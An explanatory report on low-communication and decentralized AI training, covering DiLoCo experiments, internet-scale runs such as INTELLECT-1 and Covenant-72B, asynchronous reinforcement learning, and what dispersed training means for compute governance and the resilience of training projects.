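Both studies used short rounds, of 30 steps in the first and 24 in the second, so they give little evidence about the quality of large models trained with rounds of several hundred steps, which save the most bandwidth. Charles and colleagues tried rounds of up to 300 steps on smaller models and found that the harm from longer rounds shrank as models grew. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports the opposite. Rounds of 1,000 steps had only a small effect on a model with 160 million weights but were noticeably worse for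 models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model trained on different text from the 600-million-weight one, which makes the comparison less reliable, but the conflicting results leave open whether larger models tolerate long rounds better.

### Less favorable results

Other groups have found larger penalties than Google did. In *AutoLoCo*, synchronous training reached a validation loss (measured on text held back from training) of 2.723, compared with 2.802 for DiLoCo. AutoLoCo, which varies the length of its rounds, reached 2.784 with 27 percent less communication than DiLoCo. If the conversion from Charles and colleagues' experiments applied here, DiLoCo would need about 1.8 times as much computation to match synchronous training, and AutoLoCo about 1.6 times. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* also found synchronous training best for its two larger models, although DiLoCo was sometimes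 slightly better for the smallest.

The most negative result comes from Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*. They used nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot, to train a model with about 550 million weights on eight GPUs, each holding one replica. After pretraining with rounds of 100 steps, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on nanochat's combined benchmark, against 0.207 for the synchronous model. The gap grew much wider in the next two stages, training on conversations and fine-tuning on example answers.

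| Test after fine-tuning | Synchronous throughout | DiLoCo throughout | DiLoCo pretraining, then synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 43.6% | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 33.0% | 24.7% | 24.5% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 5.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.4% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

ARC-Easy and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, usually with four options, so the DiLoCo models did no better than guessing. Returning to synchronous training after pretraining didn't help. Acker and colleagues suggest that the replicas' internal representations drift apart during long rounds, and that averaging them produces a model that predicts text well but adapts poorly to new tasks. If they are right, a developer could finish an expensive pretraining run with a good loss and only then discover that the model adapts poorly.

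The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because pretraining had already gone worse than it should have. Acker and colleagues report a loss gap of 0.15 to 0.20 and call it consistent with earlier work, but Charles and colleagues measured only 0.045 for the same model size and number of replicas, though on different text. Acker and colleagues took their round length and outer learning rate from studies of this kind, but nanochat trains part of the model with Muon, whereas Charles and colleagues used AdamW. Poorly matched settings could explain the larger gap. A model this small can also barely answer multiple-choice questions, so a moderate deficit in pretraining may determine whether it learns to answer them at all.

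Google tested the same concern by giving each of its five-billion-weight models, trained on one trillion tokens, the same shortened version of Gemma 4's post-training.

| Test after post-training | Synchronous | Decoupled DiLoCo | Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 21.4 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| GMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 23.8 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
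| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0 | 22.6 | 22.0 |

Neither Decoupled DiLoCo model collapsed, but both were about three points worse on MMLU-Pro, the only sign of lost quality. Their scores on arithmetic problems probably vary too much to count as a real gain, since the two models differ by almost seven points. Douillard, Rush and colleagues conclude that the method has to match synchronous training during pretraining, because later stages don't close a gap. These results are better evidence about well-tuned runs than the nanochat study, which used a model about a ninth as large and far less computation. The nanochat result still shows that a developer can't judge a low-communication run by its loss curve alone.

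### How far the tests are from frontier scale

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, based on the figures for Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design. Training Google's five-billion-weight model on one trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²², or about one 16,000th as many, assuming six operations per weight per token. Google ran its experiments on thousands of chips at most and simulated the failures of a machine with up to 2.4 million chips.

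| Method and test | Distance | Scale | Measured cost | Computation relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training, Nvidia | About 1,000 km | 340 billion weights, 2 sites | Less than 4% of training speed | Speed test only |
| DiLoCo, Charles and colleagues | Simulated links | 10 billion weights, 200 billion tokens, 4 replicas | 0.3% higher loss, or about 6% more computation | 1/40,000 |
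| Decoupled DiLoCo, Douillard, Rush and colleagues | Not a test of distance | 5 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens, 8 learners | 0.3 points lower on text, 0.1 higher on vision | 1/16,000 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo across regions, Douillard | Four US regions | 12 billion weights, 8 learners | Almost no idle time; quality not reported | Unknown |
| DiLoCo in nanochat, Acker and colleagues | Eight GPUs, no distance | About 550 million weights, 8 replicas | Slightly worse after pretraining, near chance on knowledge tests after fine-tuning | Less than 1/1,000,000 |

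## How large have training runs over the public internet become?

The largest training run over the public internet, measured by computation, is Covenant-72B, which produced a language model with 72 billion weights in early 2026. The run took about 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, a thousandth as many as training Grok 4. A shortage of machines and of money to pay for them now limits the size of such runs more than bandwidth does.

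### INTELLECT-1

The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 from October 10 to November 22, 2024. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, call it the first model with ten billion weights trained in a run spread around the globe. Training on one trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² operations.

Thirty companies and individuals supplied the machines, including Hugging Face, Arcee AI and people who gave only an online handle. Each node was a server with eight H100s and held a full copy of the model. The run began with four nodes and grew to as many as 14, or 112 GPUs, in up to eight data centers across North America, Europe and Asia.

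The links between nodes carried between 500 megabits and four gigabits per second. Prime Intellect used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps, which took 38 minutes, and then rounded each value of the outer gradients from 32 bits to eight. The nodes sorted the values into 256 equal intervals around their average and sent only each value's interval number. They added up the results at full precision. Communicating only every 100 steps and sending eight-bit values cut traffic 400-fold compared with exchanging 32-bit gradients at every step.

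The cost in time depended on how far apart the nodes were:

| Location of nodes | Median time per exchange | Share of time spent computing | Utilization of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange (baseline) | None | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

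The nodes exchanged data in a ring, so the slowest link limited the speed of the whole exchange. Because fast links sometimes slowed down for no apparent reason, a background program kept measuring the connections and ordered the nodes to make the ring's slowest link as fast as possible.

Nodes could join and leave during the run. A new node first had to download the current model from another node, which took 30 to 60 minutes. Prime Intellect tried letting the other nodes keep training during the download, but the new node's loss then rose briefly when it started, so the whole run paused instead. The pauses were acceptable because new nodes arrived only every few days. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the system dropped any node that sent none for six seconds. If a node failed during an exchange, the rest repeated the exchange without it. But when four of 12 nodes disappeared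 at once, training became unstable, and the engineers went back to a saved copy of the model.

INTELLECT-1 was a mediocre model for its time. It answered 37.5 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's first LLaMA models, released in early 2023 and also trained on one trillion tokens, scored 35.1 percent with seven billion weights and 46.9 percent with 13 billion. INTELLECT-1 scored below both on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Prime Intellect did not train a synchronous version on the same data, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from DiLoCo and how much from the choice of text. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about equal to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained with a similar amount of computation around the same time, and considers this evidence that the loss in quality was modest.

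Prime Intellect's next models, INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3, concentrated on reinforcement learning. Other groups took up pretraining over the internet.

### Consilience and Covenant-72B

Nous Research, another startup, trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, on 1.2 trillion tokens, using nearly five times the computation of INTELLECT-1. The company's network, Psyche, uses DeMo, which exchanges a small selection of values at every step. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, replicas can shrink these messages more than threefold by sending only the sign of each selected value, plus or minus. The program that coordinates the run runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, but only approved participants could contribute to Consilience.

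The model performed worse than INTELLECT-1, scoring 24 percent on MMLU, no better than guessing. Nous Research ended the run and, in *The Next Phase of Psyche*, described it as proof that training at this size works over internet connections, adding that it would now move "from provability to performance". Psyche has since done better at the smaller job of fine-tuning an existing model. According to *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, also from Nous Research, 24 nodes processed 144,000 tokens per second, and all communication happened during computation, so it added no time. The resulting model beat a version that the company had trained centrally.

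Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence so far that a large model can learn well this way. According to *checkpoint one*, a post by Templar, the project behind the run, the company Covenant AI started training on September 12, 2025. Covenant AI published the results in March 2026. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs could take part. Contributors earned tokens of Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work. A program called Gauntlet scored their contributions and excluded any that looked useless or dishonest. At least 70 participants contributed at some point. The system accepted up to 20 in each round, and the average was 16.9.

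Each participant held a full replica of the model and trained it for 20 minutes, or 30 inner steps. It then used SparseLoCo to select 64 of every 4,096 values and sent each one using two bits for the value and 12 for its position. *Covenant-72B* reports that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips computed 94.5 percent of the time even though the model was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1.

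The same document lists link speeds of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which can't be right. Each message was about two gigabytes, so uploading one at that speed would take more than two minutes, and downloading everyone else's would take about ten. The figures roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes, which are eight times as large. In that case, participants had download speeds of about four gigabits per second, which are common in data centers but rare in homes.

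Covenant AI tested several models under the same conditions, without giving them example answers first, which is why INTELLECT-1 scores lower here than in its own report:

| Model | Training | Weights and tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (science) | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | 24.2% | 31.1% | 63.7% |
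| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion, 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion, 2 trillion | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B performs roughly as well as LLaMA-2-70B and took a little over half the computation to train. Better training text probably explains part of the difference, since LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Covenant-72B is far behind current models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 (*ImportAI 449*, 2026).

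### Splitting the model among small machines

Each participant in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B needed machines that could hold a full replica of the model, which rules out almost everyone. Eight B200s, for example, rent for about $50 an hour. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) concludes that a network of individuals has to split the model itself across their machines. Pipeline parallelism does this, but home internet connections are far too slow for the traffic it creates.

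Pluralis Research found a way to shrink that traffic. Between layers, a model represents each token as thousands of numbers. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) describes how to restrict those numbers to a subspace, a much smaller set of possible combinations, so that a machine can send a few coordinates and the next machine can reconstruct the rest. This removes up to 99 percent of the traffic in both directions. The team used it to train models over links of 80 megabits per second, and matched the learning curves of models trained in a data center with links more than a thousand times as fast. The method also suits larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but roughly quadruples the computation, which leaves more time for sending.

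Pluralis first used the method in a public run of a model with 7.5 billion weights. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run, which trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, 330 outside nodes, mostly with consumer GPUs, took part alongside some machines that Pluralis ran. The model was split into seven stages, and several machines held copies of each. Separate programs that needed no GPU sent every microbatch through one machine per stage, favoring faster machines. Machines holding the same stage averaged a small fraction of their weights from time to time in the background.

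Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63 percent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s. In tests on a smaller model, training suffered only when less than about 85 percent of the machines' contributions to the averaging arrived. But the whole network processed only 170,000 tokens per second, about as many as 22 H100s would at 40 percent of their peak speed.

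Macrocosmos, another company that builds on Bittensor, tried pipeline parallelism on a much bigger model in 2026. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes training a model with 100 billion weights on 48 older A100 GPUs in five US data centers, at about 65 percent of the speed the same chips would reach side by side. Macrocosmos rented every machine, so the run tested the internet links but not cooperation between owners. The company stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At 9,000 tokens per second, training on the usual 20 tokens per weight would have taken seven years.

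| Run | Date | Method | Machines | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | DiLoCo | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 1/8,000 |
| Consilience | 2025 | DeMo | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 2025–2026 | SparseLoCo | Usually up to 160 B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | Compressed pipeline | 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/19,000 |
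| Orion-100B | 2026 | Compressed pipeline | 48 A100s | 7 × 10²⁰ | 1/760,000 |

A newer model, Teutonic-I, scores higher than any of these without joint training. It has 8.6 billion weights and came out of a 70-day contest on Bittensor that ended in August 2026. Competitors downloaded the current best model, improved it on their own machines by any means they liked, and replaced it if their version predicted text measurably better. The best model was replaced 203 times. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports 75 percent on MMLU, compared with 67 for Covenant-72B, but doesn't name the training data or say whether they included the test questions. Since each competitor trained separately, the contest needs almost no bandwidth, but every step has to fit on one competitor's hardware. TAO Daily's *teutonic is live* (2026) reports that the contest's founder had announced a model with one trillion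 weights.

### Growth and its ceilings

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about one-thousandth as much computation as the largest frontier runs. Decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year, while frontier runs grew fivefold a year. If both rates held, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

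Later runs suggest that 20 times a year is too high an estimate of growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 and appeared 16 months later. That is growth of about five times a year, the same as at the frontier. At 20 times a year, a run finishing in late 2026 would have used about 50 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. Instead, Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B used less than Covenant-72B. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but most of the earlier growth started from tiny experiments, and the gap with the frontier is no longer clearly closing.

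Epoch AI also considered how large such networks could become, comparing them to Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, Folding@home performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network that fast could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues count about 280,000 GPUs in the project but warn that its work was very different from AI training, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of scale.

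Spending on Bitcoin mining suggests a higher limit for training runs over the public internet. Miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. That equipment can't train models, but the same money would buy roughly one gigawatt of AI data center, which could perform 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, six times as many as Grok 4's training took. People might spend that much on AI hardware if a network paid them as reliably as Bitcoin does.

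From these two cases, Epoch AI infers that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but it thinks they are unlikely to assemble a frontier amount of computing power this decade.

### Bandwidth, machines and money

Without the new methods, replicas would exchange gradients at every step, and Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second would take 5,000 years. With four-bit values and moderate sparsification, it expects that INTELLECT-1's links could support a model eight times as large, trained with 64 times as much computation. Streaming would allow another fourfold increase in computation, bringing a run to 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is still about a thirtieth of Grok 4's total, but SparseLoCo sends far fewer values than this calculation assumes.

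Bandwidth limits who can join. Pluralis required 200 megabits per second from each contributor after tests at 50 and 100 megabits produced many more failed exchanges. That is more than three times Epoch AI's figure for a typical home upload. The machines in the other runs were mostly in data centers. So there are far fewer usable machines than one would expect from the number of GPUs in the world.

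Covenant AI paid participants, but too few joined to reach the planned number of tokens in time, so it had to extend its training schedule partway through. Judging by its settings, the run processed about 200 million tokens in each 21-minute round, which works out to 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Epoch AI had estimated the network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. At 7 × 10¹⁶, it would be more than 4,000 times slower.

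At $50 an hour for each participant, the whole run would have cost about $1.6 million. With the same methods and prices, a run the size of Grok 4 would cost $1.7 billion, and finishing it in 100 days would take more than 14,000 participants with eight B200s each. These figures do not include Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for 10,000 separate replicas. For comparison, Kryś and colleagues estimate that the leading startups in this field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025.

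Payment in a network's own tokens is also unreliable. After its record run, Covenant AI left Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, said the promise that no single entity controls the network "is a lie". According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, the token lost 15 percent of its value. This cut the pay of everyone contributing machines.

### Rules that count on large data centers

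Many proposals for governing AI assume that frontier training needs large data centers, which a government can find, inspect and, in an emergency, switch off. Kryś and colleagues see three ways low-communication training weakens that assumption. First, more people could build capable models. Second, a developer could avoid legal thresholds by splitting a run into smaller jobs at several cloud companies. They call this compute structuring. Cloud companies could look for traffic between these jobs, but INTELLECT-1's nodes communicated only every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to hide could vary the timing. Third, a network whose machines coordinate directly might have no off-switch.

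*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically within a decade. It cites an even more skeptical researcher, Mueller, who holds that AI computing is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, think such fears are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they point out that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across all their sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies can see which customers rent large amounts of computing power. Connecting secret sites would also require laying fiber, which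 involves visible construction. According to the article, reinforcement learning could weaken this argument because it needs less communication. Kryś and colleagues agree that computing power still matters. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead because those companies can adopt any improvement that decentralized projects find, and they consider export controls on chips still useful.

For frontier models, the evidence from actual runs favors Heim and Pilz. But some rules apply well below the frontier. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of that. A network as fast as Folding@home could pass the threshold in two months without anyone owning a large data center. Epoch AI similarly concludes that decentralized projects limit the size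 of model that regulation can reach if enforcement depends on large data centers.

The off-switch problem is still mostly hypothetical, because all of these runs depended on some central service. Pluralis approves each machine that joins and gives it credentials that soon expire, so it could end a run by not renewing them. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage at one company, Cloudflare. INTELLECT-1 ran over a private network from a single provider. Psyche's coordinator would be harder to stop because it runs on a public blockchain, but a known company still develops the software.

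### What carries over to a frontier developer

A company with ten large sites would have an easier task than Covenant AI in several ways. It would own its machines, could lay its own fiber, wouldn't need to check whether participants are honest, and would have fewer replicas. Covenant-72B averaged about 17 replicas, twice as many as in Google's main experiments, and used roughly 16 times as much computation as the largest of those experiments. It is therefore useful evidence that the methods work in a longer run of a larger model. But without a synchronous run of the same model for comparison, it can't show how much the methods reduce quality.

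The internet runs provide less evidence about what happens inside each site. Each replica of INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B needed at most one server with eight GPUs. In a frontier run, a replica could occupy thousands of chips and use expert parallelism, which none of these runs did. The losses they survived were mostly of single machines, but a developer that loses one of three equal sites loses a third of its replicas at once. When INTELLECT-1 lost that share, it had to go back to a saved copy.

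## Can reinforcement learning be spread more easily than pretraining?

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread than pretraining because most of the work is generating text, which machines can do without exchanging data with one another. Companies already spread this work at large scale. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model with about one trillion weights while clusters in the United States and Europe generated the text. Updating the weights is still hard to spread.

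### The loop

In pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts, called rollouts, at tasks such as solving math problems or fixing software. A grader, often a program that checks the answer or runs tests, scores the rollouts. A trainer then changes the model's weights to make higher-scoring rollouts more likely.

In a widely used method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model attempts each problem several times, and the trainer compares each attempt with the others. In its simplest form,

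advantage = score − average score of the group

If four of 16 attempts succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The trainer makes the tokens in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

A rollout depends only on the task and the weights, so machines working on different rollouts don't need each other's results. The chips that share one copy of a large model still need fast links to each other, but there can be fairly few of them. At 8 bits per weight, a model with one trillion weights fits in the memory of 13 H100s, while training it requires the memory of at least 150.

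The trainer sends new weights to the machines that generate text, and they send back the text and its scores. The text is much smaller than the weights. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a run with 4,096 rollouts per batch, each up to 65,536 tokens long. At four bytes per token, the text of a batch takes up at most 1.1 gigabytes, compared with 212 gigabytes for the model's weights at 16 bits.

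Machines running mixture-of-experts models can have much more data to send back. Training may route a token to different experts than the generating machine used, which makes learning less stable, so Cursor's machines also send back a record of the experts they used. With eight experts chosen in each of 50 layers and one byte per choice, this adds 400 bytes per token, or up to 107 gigabytes for a batch of that size. Sending that over 25 minutes would still require only 0.6 gigabits per second.

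### Learning from slightly old rollouts

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the trainer waits for every rollout in a batch, and the generating machines then wait for new weights. Some rollouts take far longer than others, so many chips stand idle. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids this by letting machines keep generating with weights that are a few updates old. Many systems also replace the weights in the middle of a rollout, so that its later tokens come from a newer version. Senghaas and colleagues found that each step took more than twice as long without this replacement.

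The same tolerance for old weights gives data time to cross long distances. Several experiments have measured how much delay is acceptable. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested delays on a small model before a larger run. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sent weights to distant machines over links with limited bandwidth. *GAC* (2026) corrects for much longer delays by adjusting the update when successive gradients become too closely aligned.

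| Test | Model | Delay in updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 1.5 billion weights | Up to 4 | Rewards matched synchronous training |
| *ECHO-2* | 8 billion weights | Up to 6 | Within about 5% of synchronous training |
| *ECHO-2* | 8 billion weights | Up to 11 | Unstable |
| *GAC*, with its correction | 8 billion weights | 16 | 53.7% average accuracy, against 53.8% for synchronous training |
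| *GAC*, with and without its correction | Not specified | 32 | Stable with it, collapse without it |

Developers of larger models have mostly kept to the shorter delays. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a limit of one update, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports an average delay of five updates. Senghaas and colleagues discarded any rollout generated by more than eight versions of the weights.

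Discarding old rollouts is the simplest correction. A second one, importance sampling, compares how likely each token is under the new and old weights:

ratio = probability under the current weights ÷ probability when generated

The trainer multiplies the token's contribution by this ratio. If a token's probability has risen from 2 to 3 percent, the ratio is 1.5. If it has risen from 2 to 15 percent, the ratio is 7.5, and one such token could distort the update. Senghaas and colleagues therefore ignored tokens with ratios below 0.5 or above 5. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar filter. Short rollouts also finish first, so a trainer that takes them in order of arrival could learn a false link between length and success. The report describes a correction for this as well.

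Delay can also slow learning. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that models improved more slowly early in training when the trainer accepted older rollouts. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), Song, Xu and colleagues found that the highest stable learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights) is roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between deliveries of new weights. Delivering weights every 16 updates instead of every four would therefore cut the highest stable learning rate to about a quarter.

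They also found that lowering the learning rate sometimes only postponed a collapse, so a run that is still improving after several days may be unstable. Their main tests used models with one and three billion weights and did not correct for delay, so the exact limits may not apply to frontier models.

### Sending a trillion weights

A model with one trillion weights takes up eight terabits at 8 bits per weight. Sending it takes 800 seconds at 10 gigabits per second and 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. Each update in the INTELLECT-3 run took about 1,500 seconds, so the slower link would deliver new weights in about half that time and the faster one in about a twentieth of it.

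Synchronous pretraining of a model this size at two sites, with five-second steps, needs 3.2 terabits per second. Reinforcement learning that sends eight terabits every 1,500 seconds averages 5.3 gigabits per second, about 600 times less. The advantage shrinks if updates are more frequent. With an update every 100 seconds, an 800-second transfer would take as long as eight updates, a longer delay than most runs have tolerated without special corrections.

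*ECHO-2* gives a condition for keeping the trainer busy:

k × time per update ≥ transfer time + time to generate k batches

where the trainer sends out new weights every k updates. With 1,500-second updates, an 800-second transfer and k = 1, only 700 seconds remain for generating each batch, so the project needs 2.1 times as much generating capacity as it would with instant transfers. With k = 4, it needs only 15 percent more, but the rollouts are up to five updates old. This is a cautious calculation, because machines can keep using the old weights while new ones arrive.

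If many sites download the weights directly from the trainer, its outgoing link becomes a bottleneck. In the ECHO-2 system, machines instead pass pieces of the weights to one another as they receive them. In a test with nine machines, this reduced the transfer time from 1,830 to 1,437 seconds.

A developer can save much more by sending only the weights that have changed. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 percent of weights stay the same from one update to the next when stored at 16 bits. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which nearly all weights change, but most of these changes disappear when the weights are rounded to 16 bits. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its 16-bit value changes. A typical update moves it by 0.000003, so it would take about 26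 updates in the same direction to change that value.

Sending only the changes to the weights cut the transfer for a model with seven billion weights from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the generating machines ended up with exactly the same weights as after a full transfer. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduced transfers 60- to 101-fold for models with eight billion to 671 billion weights.

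Cursor used this approach for its trillion-weight model, and the changes took up a few gigabytes per update. Five gigabytes would take four seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. The trainer uploaded the changes to ordinary cloud storage, and each generating cluster downloaded them from there, with no direct link to the trainer. The generating machines and other supporting services had partial or complete outages during the run, many of which did not stop training.

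### INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3

INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect released in May 2025, is the best-documented reinforcement learning run on machines belonging to many owners. It started from QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion weights already trained with reinforcement learning. More than 800 outside nodes generated the rollouts, according to Epoch AI. Other machines checked the rollouts, and one trusted cluster updated the weights.

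Relay servers took an average of 14 minutes to deliver the 62 gigabytes of weights to all nodes. In the main experiment, collecting enough checked rollouts for the next batch took another 29 minutes. Together, these took 43 minutes, about as long as two of the trainer's 21-minute steps, so the trainer could work almost without a break by using rollouts that were two steps old.

The outside machines performed about 4.5 times as much computation as the trainer, partly because the system discarded groups in which every attempt had received the same score and generated new ones until it had a full batch. Epoch AI points out that generation also takes more chip time than its arithmetic alone would require, because the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory.

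The finished model was only slightly better than the one it started from. Its score on AIME 2024, a math competition, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, while its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gain to the starting model's earlier reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. INTELLECT-2 therefore shows that the loop works over the internet, but it doesn't show how much a model can gain from it.

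For INTELLECT-3, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion weights, Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster of 512 H200 GPUs. Reinforcement learning used 60 servers with eight GPUs each, with 16 servers for the trainer and 44 for generation. The company hasn't said why it chose one cluster. Its release announcement, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), calls asynchronous training the only practical way to scale reinforcement learning to long tasks, and such training would still have been possible across distant data centers.

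One possible explanation is that the company already had a cluster with fast links. It needed one to fine-tune the model on example answers before reinforcement learning, because that stage used all 512 GPUs together. It therefore had little reason to look elsewhere for machines to generate outputs.

The size of the model may also have mattered. At the speed of INTELLECT-2's network, sending all of INTELLECT-3's weights would have taken 48 minutes, almost twice as long as an update. Sending only the changes could have cut this to under a minute, judging by Hu and colleagues' results, which include tests on the same base model. But INTELLECT-3 used the Muon optimizer, and Miahi and Belilovsky's explanation for why so few weights change covers only optimizers like Adam.

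Spreading out generation can also save money, because generation can run on cheaper chips. In the ECHO-2 tests, a trainer on four data center GPUs using rollouts from consumer GPUs reached the same accuracy as a centralized system for about a third less money. With a larger model and a different comparison system, the saving was under 5 percent.

### The trainer still needs fast links

The trainer computes gradients and updates weights just as in pretraining, so it needs either a tightly linked cluster or one of the methods for multi-site training. If a frontier developer used 100,000 chips for reinforcement learning and divided them as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3, the trainer would have about 27,000, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If the trainer stopped, the other sites could keep generating rollouts, but the model would stop improving.

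Splitting the trainer between sites may be easier than splitting a pretraining run, because the trainer's updates can be further apart in time. INTELLECT-2's trainer made eight updates in each 21-minute step, or one about every 160 seconds. For a trillion-weight model, exchanging 16-bit gradients between two sites at one terabit per second would take 16 seconds. That would add 10 percent to a 160-second update but more than quadruple a five-second pretraining step. A frontier trainer with many more chips would probably make faster updates and lose some of this advantage.

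Low-communication methods may work for reinforcement learning too. Miahi and Belilovsky let several trainers work separately for eight steps at a time, as in DiLoCo, and then exchange only the changes large enough to survive rounding. Their method matched ordinary DiLoCo on math problems for four models and sent over 17 times less data in the largest test. That test used a model with only seven billion weights, so the method remains unproven at frontier scale.

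### How much of a project's computing can be scattered

Frontier developers don't publish a full breakdown of their computing among pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, experiments and serving users. The available figures cover only reinforcement learning, where generation took 82 percent of the computation for INTELLECT-2 and 73 percent of the GPUs for INTELLECT-3. A rough estimate for a whole project is still possible, because most of the other work consists of separate jobs. Different sites can answer different users, generate different synthetic data or run different experiments. If the trainer takes 27 percent of the computing for reinforcement learning, then

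share that can be scattered = 100% − pretraining share − 0.27 × reinforcement learning share

The table applies this to three hypothetical projects.

| Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data, experiments and users | Can be scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 77% |

A plausible estimate is therefore between half and three-quarters, without multi-site training. This depends mainly on how much computing goes to pretraining, and it assumes that every experiment fits at one site, which may not be true of trial runs near frontier size.

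## Would destroying one site still stop a dispersed project?

Destroying one site would slow a dispersed project but not stop it, if every site can train the whole model and the software can carry on without a lost one. If a 100-day run on ten equal sites lost one of them halfway through, it would finish less than a week late. Attacks on several sites at once, or on shared infrastructure such as cables and control software, could still cause long delays.

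### How much time a strike costs

Suppose an attack destroys a fraction f of a project's computing capacity when R days of work remain. Without replacements, the rest of the run takes

remaining time = R ÷ (1 − f)

If a 100-day training run loses one of its ten equal sites at day 50, the remaining work takes 55.6 days instead of 50. Losing five sites makes it take 100 days.

If the developer can replace the lost chips after T days, the run loses at most a fraction f of T days' work. Therefore

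delay = the smaller of R × f ÷ (1 − f) and f × T

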